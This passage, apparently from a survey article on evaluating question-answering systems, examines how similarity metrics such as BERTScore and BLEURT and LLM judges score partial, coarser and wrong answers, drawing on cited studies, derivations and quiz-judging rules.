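| Partial | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Wrong | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Partial answers score on average 0.71 higher than wrong ones on the benchmark, but only 0.10 to 0.24 higher on the models' own answers. Gemini's wrong answers score higher on average than its alternative-correct ones. If the gap shrinks this much for the best metric in the comparison, the 78% is probably too high as well.

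### Human marks

Most other datasets cannot be used to test whether similarity scores separate partial answers from correct and wrong ones, because they label answers only "correct" or "incorrect". Under the instructions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, an answer is incorrect if it covers only part of the question or lacks a necessary specification.

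Yes-or-no labels can still show whether a metric separates correct answers from the rest, though the result depends heavily on the cutoff. On the answers collected by Balamurali and Cheng, BERTScore's accuracy was 48.8%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Their accuracy and F1 figures imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a metric that accepted every answer would have been about 73% accurate. BERTScore rejected about two thirds of the correct answers but accepted only about 9% of the wrong ones. Its scores therefore did help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but the cutoff was too strict for comparing long answers with short references.

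The Matthews correlation coefficient shows this better than accuracy does. It is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the human labels and 1 when they match perfectly. BERTScore got 0.25, the entailment test 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.64, while a small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, got 0.004. BLEURT's figures match BERTScore's to three decimal places, which is unlikely for two different metrics, so one row may be a copy of the other.

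Outside short-answer questions, recent comparisons of embedding similarity with human judgments vary widely in their results. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) tested whether solutions with similar embeddings had received similar marks. Across several embedding models and ways of transcribing the handwriting, the best Spearman correlation was 0.198. *SEFORA* (2026) compared embedding scores with annotators' ratings of the similarity between pairs of comments on student essays. BERTScore and two small embedding models had correlations below 0.3, but a larger OpenAI model reached 0.67 when each comment began with a phrase describing the type of text.

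The *SEFORA* result is a reason not to judge all embedding scores by the small models in older studies. But the *SEFORA* annotators rated similarity, which embedding scores are meant to measure. In the physics study, the marks were for correctness, and the scores did far worse.

### Medical answers and biographies

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions without showing them the choices. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each of the 30,912 answers with the answer key. The answers it accepted had an average cosine similarity to the key of 0.695, and those it rejected averaged 0.284. Another comparison from 2026 seems to contradict this result.

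In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) prompted 36 models for facts about thousands of people, tools and organisations. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a person's job, employer and field. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response contained at least one specific true fact that the model could not have guessed or taken from the prompt. Excluding responses in which the model declined to answer, those with such a fact had an average similarity of 0.88 to a reference profile, and those without one averaged 0.80. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

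Li and Shi argue that embeddings mainly capture topic. An invented biography of a computer scientist still describes work in computer science, because the prompt specifies the field. On this account, similarity scores separate right answers from wrong ones only when the wrong answers are off topic.

Comparing the two studies is a poor test because they used different embedding models. Some embedding models give nearly all pairs a high score, so a gap of 0.08 in one could matter as much as a much larger gap in another. Nananukul and Kejriwal's study allows a better comparison because it used the same embedding model to score two tasks. In the second task, language models saw only the answer choices and had to reconstruct the question, and the judge decided whether each reconstruction matched the original. The table shows the average similarities and the AUC, which here is the chance that a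 text the judge accepted scores higher than one it rejected.

| | Medical answers | Reconstructed questions | Biographies and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reference | 3.4 words on average | 82 words on average | 100–200 words |
| Accepted | 0.695 | 0.571 | 0.88 |
| Rejected | 0.284 | 0.431 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.871 | 0.734 | – |

A wrong reconstruction is usually on topic because the model wrote it from the choices of the real question. This could explain why the similarity gap between accepted and rejected texts falls from 0.41 to 0.14. But the references are also about 24 times as long, which could also explain the drop.

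Topic can't be the whole explanation, because most wrong medical answers are also on topic, yet rejected answers average only 0.284. A misdiagnosis, for example, still names a disease, often one with similar symptoms. Almost every word in a three- or four-word reference helps to make the answer right or wrong, whereas most words in a long text can stay the same while the decisive one changes.

*KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) supports this account with an example about how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference answer is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", but a model answered "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test". Human raters gave the model's answer 0.063 out of 1, while its ROUGE-L score was 0.713. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which words of a sentence answer the question, and used its predictions to weight the words in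 existing metrics.

They then compared the metrics with human ratings of correctness on four datasets. On MS MARCO, where reference answers average 16.6 words, weighting raised BERTScore's Pearson correlation with the ratings from 0.46 to 0.67. On NarrativeQA, where reference answers average 4.7 words, the correlation stayed at 0.78, presumably because such short answers have few irrelevant words. With the same weights, BLEU-1, which just counts shared words, rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on MS MARCO, so matching words by meaning added nothing there once the words were weighted.

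How well similarity scores separate right from wrong answers depends on how much text the answers have in common, and a shared topic is one source of common text. The Paris and Madrid pairs of Hoche and colleagues, which differ only in the key fact, are an extreme case. The medical result shows that similarity can work fairly well for bare short answers, but its AUC of 0.871 means that about one pair in eight comes out in the wrong order. Counting shared words, with rare words weighted more, gives an AUC of 0.835, so the embeddings add little.

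Many of the correct answers were also easy to recognise, because 3,892 of the answers the judge accepted, about a quarter, repeated the correct choice word for word. If those had a similarity of 1 to the key, the other accepted answers averaged about 0.60, which is well above 0.284 but below the chemistry program's cutoff for half a mark. By the same cutoffs, the average biography that the judge rejected would get half a mark. These numbers come from different embedding models, so a cutoff cannot be carried from one setting to another.

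Neither study directly measures agreement with human judgment, because both sort the answers by an LLM judge's verdict. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a licensed veterinarian review 50 of the medical verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49, but saw the judge's verdict and reasons first, which may have encouraged agreement. The biography verdict is also a poor measure of correctness, because an answer with one specific true fact passes however many errors it contains. An embedding reflects the whole text, and this mismatch may account for some of the overlap that Li and Shi found.

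### Errors added in steps

A cleaner test of a metric is to make answers worse by known amounts and see whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with paragraph-length answers from Wikipedia. Software and a language model paraphrased each answer, picked out its facts, ranked them by importance and divided them into four groups. The language model then replaced the facts with plausible errors, one group at a time, to produce five versions of each answer, from fully correct to badly wrong.

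The study compares LLM judges with metrics that split an answer into claims and check each one. It does not test BERTScore, BLEURT or any other similarity metric. The factual part of Ragas, which leaves out the embedding score described earlier, had a correlation of −0.87 with the error level, where −1 would be perfect. Six open models used as judges had correlations from −0.62 to −0.74. These models were fairly small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now.

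The method would be a hard test for a similarity metric. In the paper's example, the first level of error changes "July 4" to "August 5" in a text of 76 words. This would hardly change an average over all the words, and the different wording of a correct paraphrase could easily lower the score more. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier project, GO FIGURE (2021), which inserted errors into summaries and tested ten metrics, including some based on semantic similarity. ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

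When applied to question answering, the design has its own weakness. The example question is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The first three levels of error change dates and other details but still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule. Only the last level changes this to Spanish rule. A grader could accept the first four versions, so a metric that tracks the error levels closely measures the accuracy of the paragraph more than the correctness of the answer.

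### Ranking systems and marking single answers

Metrics usually agree with people more closely about whole systems than about single answers, because random errors cancel out in an average. Even a weak metric can therefore rank systems well. Suppose correct answers score 0.70 on average and wrong ones 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. For a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the correct answer scores higher only 64% of the time, so nobody should use this metric to mark a single answer. Now suppose that one system gets 70% of its answers right and another 50%. Their expected averages are

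$$0.7\times0.70 + 0.3\times0.60 = 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times0.70 + 0.5\times0.60 = 0.65.$$

With 1,000 questions per system, chance changes the difference between the average scores by only about 0.009, so the better system has the higher average about 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the metric's errors are unrelated to which system wrote the answer. If the weaker system tends to repeat more of the reference's wording, and so scores 0.03 higher whether it is right or wrong, its average becomes 0.68 and it ranks above the stronger system. Adding questions then only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Real systems differ in ways that could cause this. In the test by Yotkova and colleagues, people classed 25% of Gemini's answers as partial but only 4% of GPT-4o's. A metric that cannot tell partial answers from complete ones would therefore overrate Gemini far more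 than GPT-4o.

Such biases matter more when scores barely vary between systems. On two sets of Greek exam questions, *Pass or Fail?* (2026) reports average BERTScores between 64% and 71% for every model, while averages from an LLM judge varied far more. Llama-8B got 66% from BERTScore and 31% from the judge on one set, and Gemma-4-26B got 69% and 83% on the other. Although the two sets differ, this suggests that one point of BERTScore can correspond to more than ten points from the judge, so a slight difference in style could outweigh a large difference in correctness. One completely wrong answer to a mathematics question got a BERTScore of 0.70, near the top of the range of system averages.

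For this reason, the 2022 paper TRUE, which collects 11 datasets for testing checks of factual consistency, argues against judging metrics by how well they rank systems. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, it instead uses the AUC on individual examples. On that measure, large entailment models and methods that generate and answer questions about a text did much better than BERTScore.

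## Why coarser correct answers score like wrong ones

Some errors in similarity scores cancel out when the scores are averaged, but errors on coarser correct answers all lower the average. Yona and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They used BLEURT to score PaLM 2-L's answers to the 12,452 questions in GRANOLA-EQ, whose answer keys run from fine to coarse. They compared each answer only with the finest reference, then grouped the answers by token F1, using the matching rule described earlier.

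| PaLM 2-L's answer | Share of answers | Mean BLEURT score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original reference | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| Matches only a coarser answer | 5.6% | 0.28 |
| Matches neither | 44.9% | 0.26 |

The middle group's roughly 700 answers score on average 0.02 above the wrong answers and 0.55 below the matches. Some score much lower than a typical wrong answer. The answer "London" gets 0.06 for "Where is Battersea Park located?", where the reference is "Battersea", and 0.05 for another question, where the reference is "Carshalton", a suburb in south London. Yona and colleagues found these examples by sorting for the lowest scores, so they are extreme cases.

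The table gives averages without any measure of spread. Two groups with nearly equal averages can still be separable if the scores within each group vary very little. Such low variation is unlikely here, because the lowest coarser answers score more than 0.2 below their group's average, about ten times the gap between the two groups. An AUC for coarser answers against wrong ones would measure the separation directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

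The labels are another weakness, because they come from word overlap with generated references and not from human judges. The first group contains only answers that share words with the reference, so part of its 0.83 may reflect shared wording. The "wrong" group may include correct answers worded differently from the answer key, and the coarser group may include a few wrong answers that share words with a listed one. The test also covers only BLEURT, so it doesn't show how cosine similarity, BERTScore or SAS would perform.

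If the averages are roughly right, BLEURT can rank a more accurate method below a less accurate one. With the smaller PaLM 2-M, DRAG, which falls back on coarser answers, answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for ordinary decoding. If BLEURT's averages for PaLM 2-L also hold for PaLM 2-M, and "I don't know" scores like a wrong answer, DRAG would average 0.47 and ordinary decoding 0.52.

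Yona and colleagues measured the failure but did not test what causes it. There are several plausible causes, which affect different metrics:

| Possible cause | Metrics it affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The score has no direction | Cosine similarity, BERTScore F1 | Derived from the formulas |
| Training ratings penalize missing detail | BLEURT, SAS, embeddings trained on similarity ratings | Inferred from how the ratings work |
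| Siblings lie closer than the broader term | Cosine similarity, possibly BERTScore | Measured on common nouns, inferred for places |
| Embeddings capture numbers poorly | Cosine similarity | Measured on financial sentences, inferred for dates |
| The question is not an input | All four in their standard forms | Derived from the inputs |
| Short answers give little context, and the model may not know the places | All four | Mostly inferred |

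### Scores without a direction

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that England contains Westcliff-on-Sea rather than the reverse. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) make the same point about dates in *TEMPS*: comparing a day with the year that contains it gives the same score as comparing the year with the day. BERTScore does compute two directional scores, precision and recall, but swapping the answers only swaps these scores, so their F1 stays the same.

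A symmetric score could still accept coarser answers if it were high for every pair in which one place contains the other. But cosine similarity can't do this without also giving high scores to siblings, such as two cities in the same country, as a short derivation shows.

Let $e$ be the embedding of "England" and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the embeddings of $n$ English towns. Scale them all to length 1, so that cosine similarity is simply the dot product. Let $m$ be the average of the town embeddings. The average similarity between England and its towns is then $c = e \cdot m$. The average similarity between two towns is $\lVert m\rVert^2$, if we include each town's similarity of 1 with itself, which hardly matters when there are many towns. The dot product of $m$ with a vector of length 1 can't exceed the length of $m$, so for positive $c$

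$$\lVert m\rVert^2 \ge c^2.$$

If England has an average similarity of 0.9 to its towns, the towns must have an average similarity of at least 0.81 to one another. More generally, if England's average is $c$, it can exceed the towns' average by at most $c - c^2$, which peaks at 0.25 when $c = 0.5$. So no matter how a model is trained, cosine similarity can't give "England" nearly full credit and the average English town nearly none. The limit applies to averages, so a particular wrong town could still score low.

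The derivation assumes that one model embeds both texts in the same way. Search systems can instead use separate encoders for queries and documents, so a term has a different embedding in each role. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) proves that two such encoders can retrieve the broader terms for a query with high probability if the embeddings have enough dimensions. In practice, the encoders did poorly on pairs far apart in the hierarchy until the researchers trained them further on such pairs. This weakness would matter most for the coarsest answers, since "England" is further from "Westcliff-on-Sea" than "Essex" is.

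Language models do encode some information about which of two words is more general. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of words into short prompts and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether the second word was a synonym, an antonym, more general, more specific or unrelated. At the best layer for each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers recognized 75% of the more general words and 84% of the more specific ones, compared with 20% by guessing.

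These classifiers used activations from a prompt that contained both words. BLEURT and SAS also process both answers together, so the limit on cosine similarity doesn't apply to them. BLEURT is the metric that failed the direct test, so cosine similarity's lack of direction can't explain that result.

### What the training ratings reward

BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations and SAS on ratings of sentence similarity. Both kinds of rating are lower when detail is missing, which is a good reason for a coarser answer to score below an exact match.

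The similarity scale puts a missing detail above a different fact, so the ratings don't explain why a coarser correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. Ratings of single words follow the same order. *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022) cites human similarity ratings for pairs of verbs. Pairs in which one verb is a broader term for the other, as "move" is for "run", averaged 6.01, while sibling pairs, in which both verbs share a broader term, averaged 4.43. In the paper's own word vectors, however, the sibling pairs had the higher average cosine similarity.

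Human raters rank the broader term first, so BLEURT's near-tie suggests that the model often fails to detect that one answer contains the other. This is an inference, because the averages alone can't show whether the fault lies in the ratings or in what the model has learned about the names.

### Siblings that lie closer than the broader term

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear. Brighton and Westcliff-on-Sea both fit phrases like "a hotel in" and "the beach at", while England often appears in sentences about governments, wars and football teams. A town may therefore share more contexts with another town than with its own country.

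*How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation* (Baroni and Lenci, 2011) introduces a dataset that can be used to test this on ordinary nouns. For each of 200 nouns, such as "alligator", it lists several kinds of words, including siblings ("lizard"), broader terms ("animal"), parts ("mouth") and random words. Baroni and Lenci represented each word by counting the words that occurred near it in about 2.7 billion words of text, then found the closest word of each kind to each noun. Siblings came closest when they counted content words within two positions of the noun, within twenty positions, or across whole documents. When they also counted function words such as "the", broader terms were no closer than random nouns.

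Lenci and Benotto (2012), in *Identifying hypernyms in distributional semantic spaces*, measured the size of this effect on part of the same dataset. For each noun, they ranked the listed words by cosine similarity and calculated the average precision of each kind, which is 1 if all words of that kind come first. Siblings scored 0.79 and broader terms (hypernyms) 0.23. A random order would give about 0.24 and 0.09, because the lists contain more siblings than broader terms. Cosine similarity therefore ranks both kinds higher than chance would, but it strongly favors siblings.

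They also designed a score with a direction, which they call invCL. It starts from $D(u,v)$, the weighted share of the contexts of $u$ that are also contexts of $v$:

$$\text{invCL}(u,v) = \sqrt{D(u,v)\,\bigl(1 - D(v,u)\bigr)}.$$

A score designed to find broader terms is high when most contexts of "lion" are also contexts of "animal", but many contexts of "animal" are not contexts of "lion". It raised the average precision of broader terms to 0.40 and lowered that of sibling terms to 0.38, but many siblings ranked near the top.

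These measurements cover common nouns and use older word vectors. Baroni and Lenci left out proper names because they doubted that such models represent them well. Applying the result to Brighton and England is therefore an inference.

The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, Ferret (2021) replaced a noun in a sentence, such as "disaster", with related words and ranked them by how little the embedding at that position changed. In BERT's last layer, a broader term came first in 11.2% of sentences, compared with 6.7% for a random ranking. A sibling came first in 7.9%, compared with 29.5% at random. Synonyms came first most often, in 35.1% of sentences, compared with 5.3% at random.

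This result is the opposite of the older one, but it depends on the candidate words. Ferret took the sibling terms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and many WordNet siblings are words a writer would not confuse with each other. In his second experiment, BERT reranked only the words that an older embedding model placed closest to each noun. A sibling ranked first 31.6% of the time and a broader term 8.5%. Siblings ranked first more often partly because WordNet lists about eleven times as many of them as broader terms for these nouns.

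Close siblings are probably the more relevant comparison for scoring answers, because a model that doesn't know where an English actress was born is more likely to name a plausible English town than a random place.

Other results for BERT suggest that it has trouble with siblings. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Garcia, who compared sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach" with versions that used "bus" and "bicycle". BERT placed the synonym closer than the word with a different meaning in fewer than half of the cases. Cao and colleagues also found that the broader terms for a word occupy a fairly distinct region of a language model's embedding space, but that the space captured the one-way nature of the relation only moderately well.

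BERTScore uses embeddings of this newer kind, so the older result doesn't apply to it directly. Ferret's result doesn't either, because Ferret kept the surrounding sentence the same, whereas BERTScore embeds the two answers separately, with no sentence around them.

### Numbers and dates

Many answers are dates or quantities, and their coarser versions are years, decades or rounded figures. Scoring these well requires embeddings that reflect a number's value as well as the fact that it is a number.

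*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embedding models score a right answer above a wrong one that differs only in a number. For each of 1,000 finance questions, it compared the two answers' cosine similarity to the question. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one gives the same investor 5%. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the right answer scored higher 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller BERT-type models 51%.

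Accuracy also depended on the format of the number. It was highest for one-digit decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and fell to 50% for four-digit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues excluded questions about dates, so applying the four-digit result to years is an inference. The task also requires the model to compare sizes, which is harder than recognizing the same year in two answers. Still, the result suggests that "August 5, 1961" will have an embedding very close to that of "August 4, 1961", since they differ by a single digit. The correct but coarser "1961" lacks the month and day and may well be further from the full correct date.

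Embeddings contain information about time, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to extract it. The method uses texts of known date to define a direction in the embedding space that represents time, then projects other texts onto it. The projections put these texts in nearly the right order when their dates fell between the known ones, but not when they fell outside that range. Cosine similarity combines the time direction with hundreds of others, most of which reflect topic and wording.

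Hassani and colleagues built a score that does represent containment between dates. They treat each date as a range of days, from day $a$ to day $b$, and replace the range with a bell curve (a Gaussian) that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu = \frac{a+b+1}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(b-a+1)^2}{12}.$$

A single day gives a very narrow curve and a year a wide one. They then compare the two curves with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution describes another:

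$$D(1 \to 2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(r - 1 - \ln r + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

The score is $1/(1+D)$. It depends on the order of the dates, because a wide curve describes a day inside it tolerably well, while a narrow curve describes a whole year very badly. Taking the reference as the first date and the candidate as the second gives these scores when the reference is "August 4, 1961":

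| Candidate | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 4, 1961 | yes | 1.00 |
| August 1961 | yes, coarser | 0.21 |
| 1961 | yes, coarser | 0.16 |
| August 5, 1961 | no | 0.14 |
| the 1960s | yes, coarser | 0.11 |
| 1962 | no | 0.09 |
| August 6, 1961 | no | 0.04 |

With "1961" as the reference and "August 4, 1961" as the candidate, the score is about 0.00001, so the formula distinguishes a candidate that is more specific than the reference from one that is less specific. It also ranks the right month and year slightly above a date that is wrong by one day. But it ranks the 1960s below that wrong date, because it rewards closeness as well as containment. For a historian, being a day out may be a smaller error than knowing only the decade, but a yes-or-no grader would rank the correct decade above the wrong date.

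Hassani and colleagues designed the formula for search, not for marking answers. They used it to train a model that reads dates in ordinary text and adds a time score to a search engine's similarity score. On one benchmark of questions about particular periods, this put a right passage first in 25.4% of searches, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method of this kind. Using the formula to mark answers would require software that finds the dates in both answers, and it could not compare places or people.

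### What two short answers leave out

In their standard forms, cosine similarity, BERTScore, BLEURT and SAS take only the candidate and reference answers as input. Suppose one question is "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" and another is "In which town was Fiona Lewis born?", both with the reference "Westcliff-on-Sea". "England" is a correct but coarser answer to the first question and doesn't answer the second. All four metrics must give it the same score in both cases because their inputs are identical, so no cutoff could accept it for the first question and reject it for the second.

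Adding the question to the input isn't enough if the score still measures similarity. As described earlier, one early attempt let BERT read the question and passage along with each answer, and this barely changed BERTScore's agreement with human judgments. Evaluators that judge the answer in light of the question correct many of these errors.

A bare name also lacks surrounding words that could show that Westcliff-on-Sea is in England, so the model can only get that link from its training. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested embedding models on a related task, matching short phrases to image captions that mention the same thing or event. The models often missed these details, whatever their size or training data. After training designed for the task, a 0.1-billion-parameter model outperformed the best 7-billion-parameter model, so the kind of training mattered more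 than size.

Models may also learn that particular words are broader than others without learning a general pattern. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ravichander and others, who trained a classifier to recognize broader terms from BERT's embeddings. Its accuracy was above 90% when the narrower word had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. If similarity metrics work the same way, they should do worst on obscure places, where a language model is also most likely to give a coarser answer.

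Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. Battersea is a well-known part of London, and many texts mention both, but BLEURT still scored "London" at 0.06 against "Battersea".

### Granuscore and the geometry of levels

If similarity mixes level of detail with everything else, one option is to measure level of detail separately. Ellinger and colleagues designed Granuscore to do this, scoring a single text from 0 to 100 without a reference answer. A higher score means a coarser text. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

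*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) points out that ordinary embedding space has no clear way to show that one word is more general than another. A hierarchy also branches at every level, so the number of terms can grow exponentially with depth. The volume of ordinary space grows more slowly with distance, so the terms at the bottom end up crowded together. Hyperbolic space has more room for them because its volume grows exponentially with distance from any point.

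Granuscore builds on a model by He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, who retrained small language models to place terms in a Poincaré ball. This is a way of drawing hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball, in which distances stretch towards the edge. Training moves related terms together and general terms towards the center. In the standard version of the ball, with radius 1, the distance between two points is

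$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

Some invented positions show how this changes which place is closer to Westcliff-on-Sea. Westcliff is 0.9 from the center, England is 0.5 from the center in the same direction, and Brighton is 0.9 from the center at an angle of 20 degrees to Westcliff. Brighton is closer to Westcliff in straight-line distance (0.31, against 0.40 for England), but England is closer in hyperbolic distance (1.85, against 2.55 for Brighton). The space near the edge is so stretched that the shortest path between two towns bends inwards, much as the path between two leaves of a tree runs through a branch.

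More specific terms then lie further from the center, so the distance indicates a term's level of detail. Granuscore combines this distance with comparisons to a fixed set of 999 names drawn at random from Wikidata. Decision trees trained on 6,702 entries from GRANOLA-EQ turn these numbers into a score, which Granuscore converts to a percentile among about 119,000 English nouns.

Ellinger and colleagues tested several methods on 1,220 other entries, checking whether each method ranked the coarser answer in a pair higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The hardest comparisons involve unrelated answers, such as "skateboarder" and "California".

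| Method | Pairs across all entries | Pairs within one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 50% | 52% |
| Ordinary MiniLM embeddings | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted with examples | 77% | 82% |
| Hierarchical embedding, distance from center only | 81% | 88% |
| Granuscore (distance and reference points) | 84% | 89% |

MiniLM is a widely used small embedding model. Its 67% measures how much decision trees can learn about detail from MiniLM's similarities to the same kind of reference points, after training on the same data. Ordinary embeddings thus contain some information about the level of detail, but much less than hierarchical ones. The 67% doesn't measure how well cosine similarity scores coarser answers.

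The distance from the center did better without any training on GRANOLA-EQ. The hierarchical model was built from a larger version of MiniLM, so most of its advantage probably comes from retraining on WordNet's hierarchy of nouns. WordNet covers common words well, but the measure may be less reliable in specialist fields.

An answer's level of detail depends only on the answer, while its truth also depends on the question and the world. Granuscore takes neither the question nor a reference as input. "Westcliff-on-Sea" and "Brighton" are both towns and should get similar scores, as should "England" and "France".

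Ellinger and colleagues also tested whether an answer's level of detail, relative to the reference, predicts that it will be wrong or that the model won't attempt the question. Six open models answered 16,689 questions from four datasets, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers. Ellinger and colleagues subtracted the reference's Granuscore from the answer's, and this difference predicted failure with an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

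Wrong answers were slightly finer than correct ones, averaging 66.0 compared with 69.6, so this weak link doesn't mean that coarser answers are more often wrong. The difference between answer and reference was larger for wrong answers mainly because their references were much finer, averaging 45.8 compared with 59.4. Models fail more often on questions that ask for fine details. The judge may also have rejected some coarser answers that were true, which would strengthen the link.

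A scorer could use Granuscore instead of the levels listed in GRANOLA-EQ to decide how much credit a correct answer deserves. The scorer would still need an entailment test, a source of facts or a capable judge to accept "England" and reject "France".

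## Whether people and language-model judges accept coarser answers

BLEURT gave "London" a score of 0.06 as the location of Battersea Park because the reference was "Battersea". That score is too low only if people think "London" deserves more credit. It may be enough for someone planning a holiday, but it is no use to a taxi driver. People's verdicts on coarser answers depend on whether they see the reference and which rules they follow, and so do the verdicts of the LLM judges that many researchers now use instead of similarity metrics.

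### Coarser answers that people accepted

Kamalloo and colleagues provide the most detailed early evidence. They collected 1,490 distinct answers to their 301 questions from 12 systems, ten that looked up passages in Wikipedia and InstructGPT prompted in two ways. Two of the researchers marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They saw only the question and the answer, could search the web for evidence, and did not know whether the answer came from a system or was the reference. They disagreed on 202 answers, which a third annotator settled. Most disagreements were about questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or had answers that change over time.

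The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. In 15.0% of these, or about 74 answers, the candidate and the reference differed in level of detail. This figure includes both finer and coarser answers. For example, "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both answer the question of where the Citrus Bowl takes place, so the candidate could be finer or coarser depending on which one the dataset lists. The boundary of this category is also unclear, since the researchers counted "the 16th century" against "1524" as a difference in how a number is written.

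All 493 answers are ones that people accepted, so they can't show how many coarser answers people rejected. Yao and Barbosa's figures imply that annotators accepted only about half of the answers that a reference entails. The design also favoured acceptance, because the annotators never saw the reference and so could not hold a candidate to its level of detail. Raters who apply the definition of answer equivalence see both answers and must reject a candidate that leaves out relevant information.

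Kamalloo and colleagues then tested three automatic graders on the same answers: BEM (the classifier trained on equivalence judgments), InstructGPT and GPT-4. They prompted InstructGPT and GPT-4 with the question, the reference, the candidate and the words "Is candidate correct?"

| Grader | Accepted, of the 493 | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Answers with unsupported claims accepted, of 47 |
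|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.23 | – |
| Token F1 | – | 0.37 | – |
| BEM | 276 (56%) | 0.70 | 18 |
| InstructGPT | 344 (70%) | 0.75 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 356 (72%) | – | 9 |

A tau of 0.75 means that InstructGPT and the annotators put about seven in eight pairs of systems in the same order. All three graders accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference only in level of detail. They struggled with questions that ask for a list and did little better than exact match where the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

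The last column of the table shows the effect of this leniency. When prompted without examples, InstructGPT wrote long answers with extra information, and the annotators marked 86 of them wrong. Of these, 47 contained claims that no source supported. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, which were answers to a tenth of all the questions. It therefore ranked this version first, at 77.1%, above the version prompted with examples, at 67.8%. The annotators scored the version prompted with examples higher, at 75.8% against 71.4%.

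BEM's success with differences in detail is surprising, because its training labels count a candidate as equivalent only if it contains at least the relevant information in the reference. It should therefore accept many finer answers and reject most coarser ones. Either many of the 74 answers were finer than the reference, or BEM is lenient in general. There is good evidence that it is lenient. *CFMatch* reports that BEM disagreed with the researchers' hand marking on 702 of 1,688 answers to the cause-and-effect questions of ROPES. It accepted sibling pairs such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday".

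The same study also tested CuratedTREC, a set of questions from the question-answering contests at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Its answer key uses text patterns instead of fixed phrases. A pattern can match "1960" with or without a month and day, so its writer decides which levels of detail to allow. Kamalloo and colleagues marked 1,872 answers to 444 of these questions. Scoring with the patterns ranked seven systems in the same order as the annotators did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT. It still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, so even a flexible key misses many answers that people accept.

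### Rules that fix the level of detail

Quiz competitions can't leave the required level of detail to each judge's taste, because contestants would complain that the judging was unfair. The organisation NAQT, whose judges are often parents who volunteer, therefore has written rules. *CFMatch*, by the researchers behind *PEDANTS*, gives these examples of how such rules apply to machine answers:

| Rule | Question | Reference | Candidate | Verdict |
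|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | What year did World War II end? | Sep 2, 1945 | 1945 | correct |
| Numbers and dates | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | incorrect |
| Less detail | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | correct |
| Less detail | What followed the late local programming after Super Bowl 50? | The Late Late Show with James Corden | The Late Show | incorrect |
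| More detail | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | correct |

The question in the first row asks "what year", so "1945" is a complete answer, although the reference also gives the day. "When" does not specify the level of detail, and the rules then require the exact date unless the question asks for an approximation. They therefore reject "2021" as the answer to when Joe Biden became president.

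The reference then sets the level of detail required for "when" questions. The reference for the Morales question is just "2009", so "2009" counts as correct. If the dataset's writer had copied the full date from the source, the same answer would count as wrong. The rule also gives "August 3, 2009" full credit, although a grader can't check the month and day against a reference of "2009".

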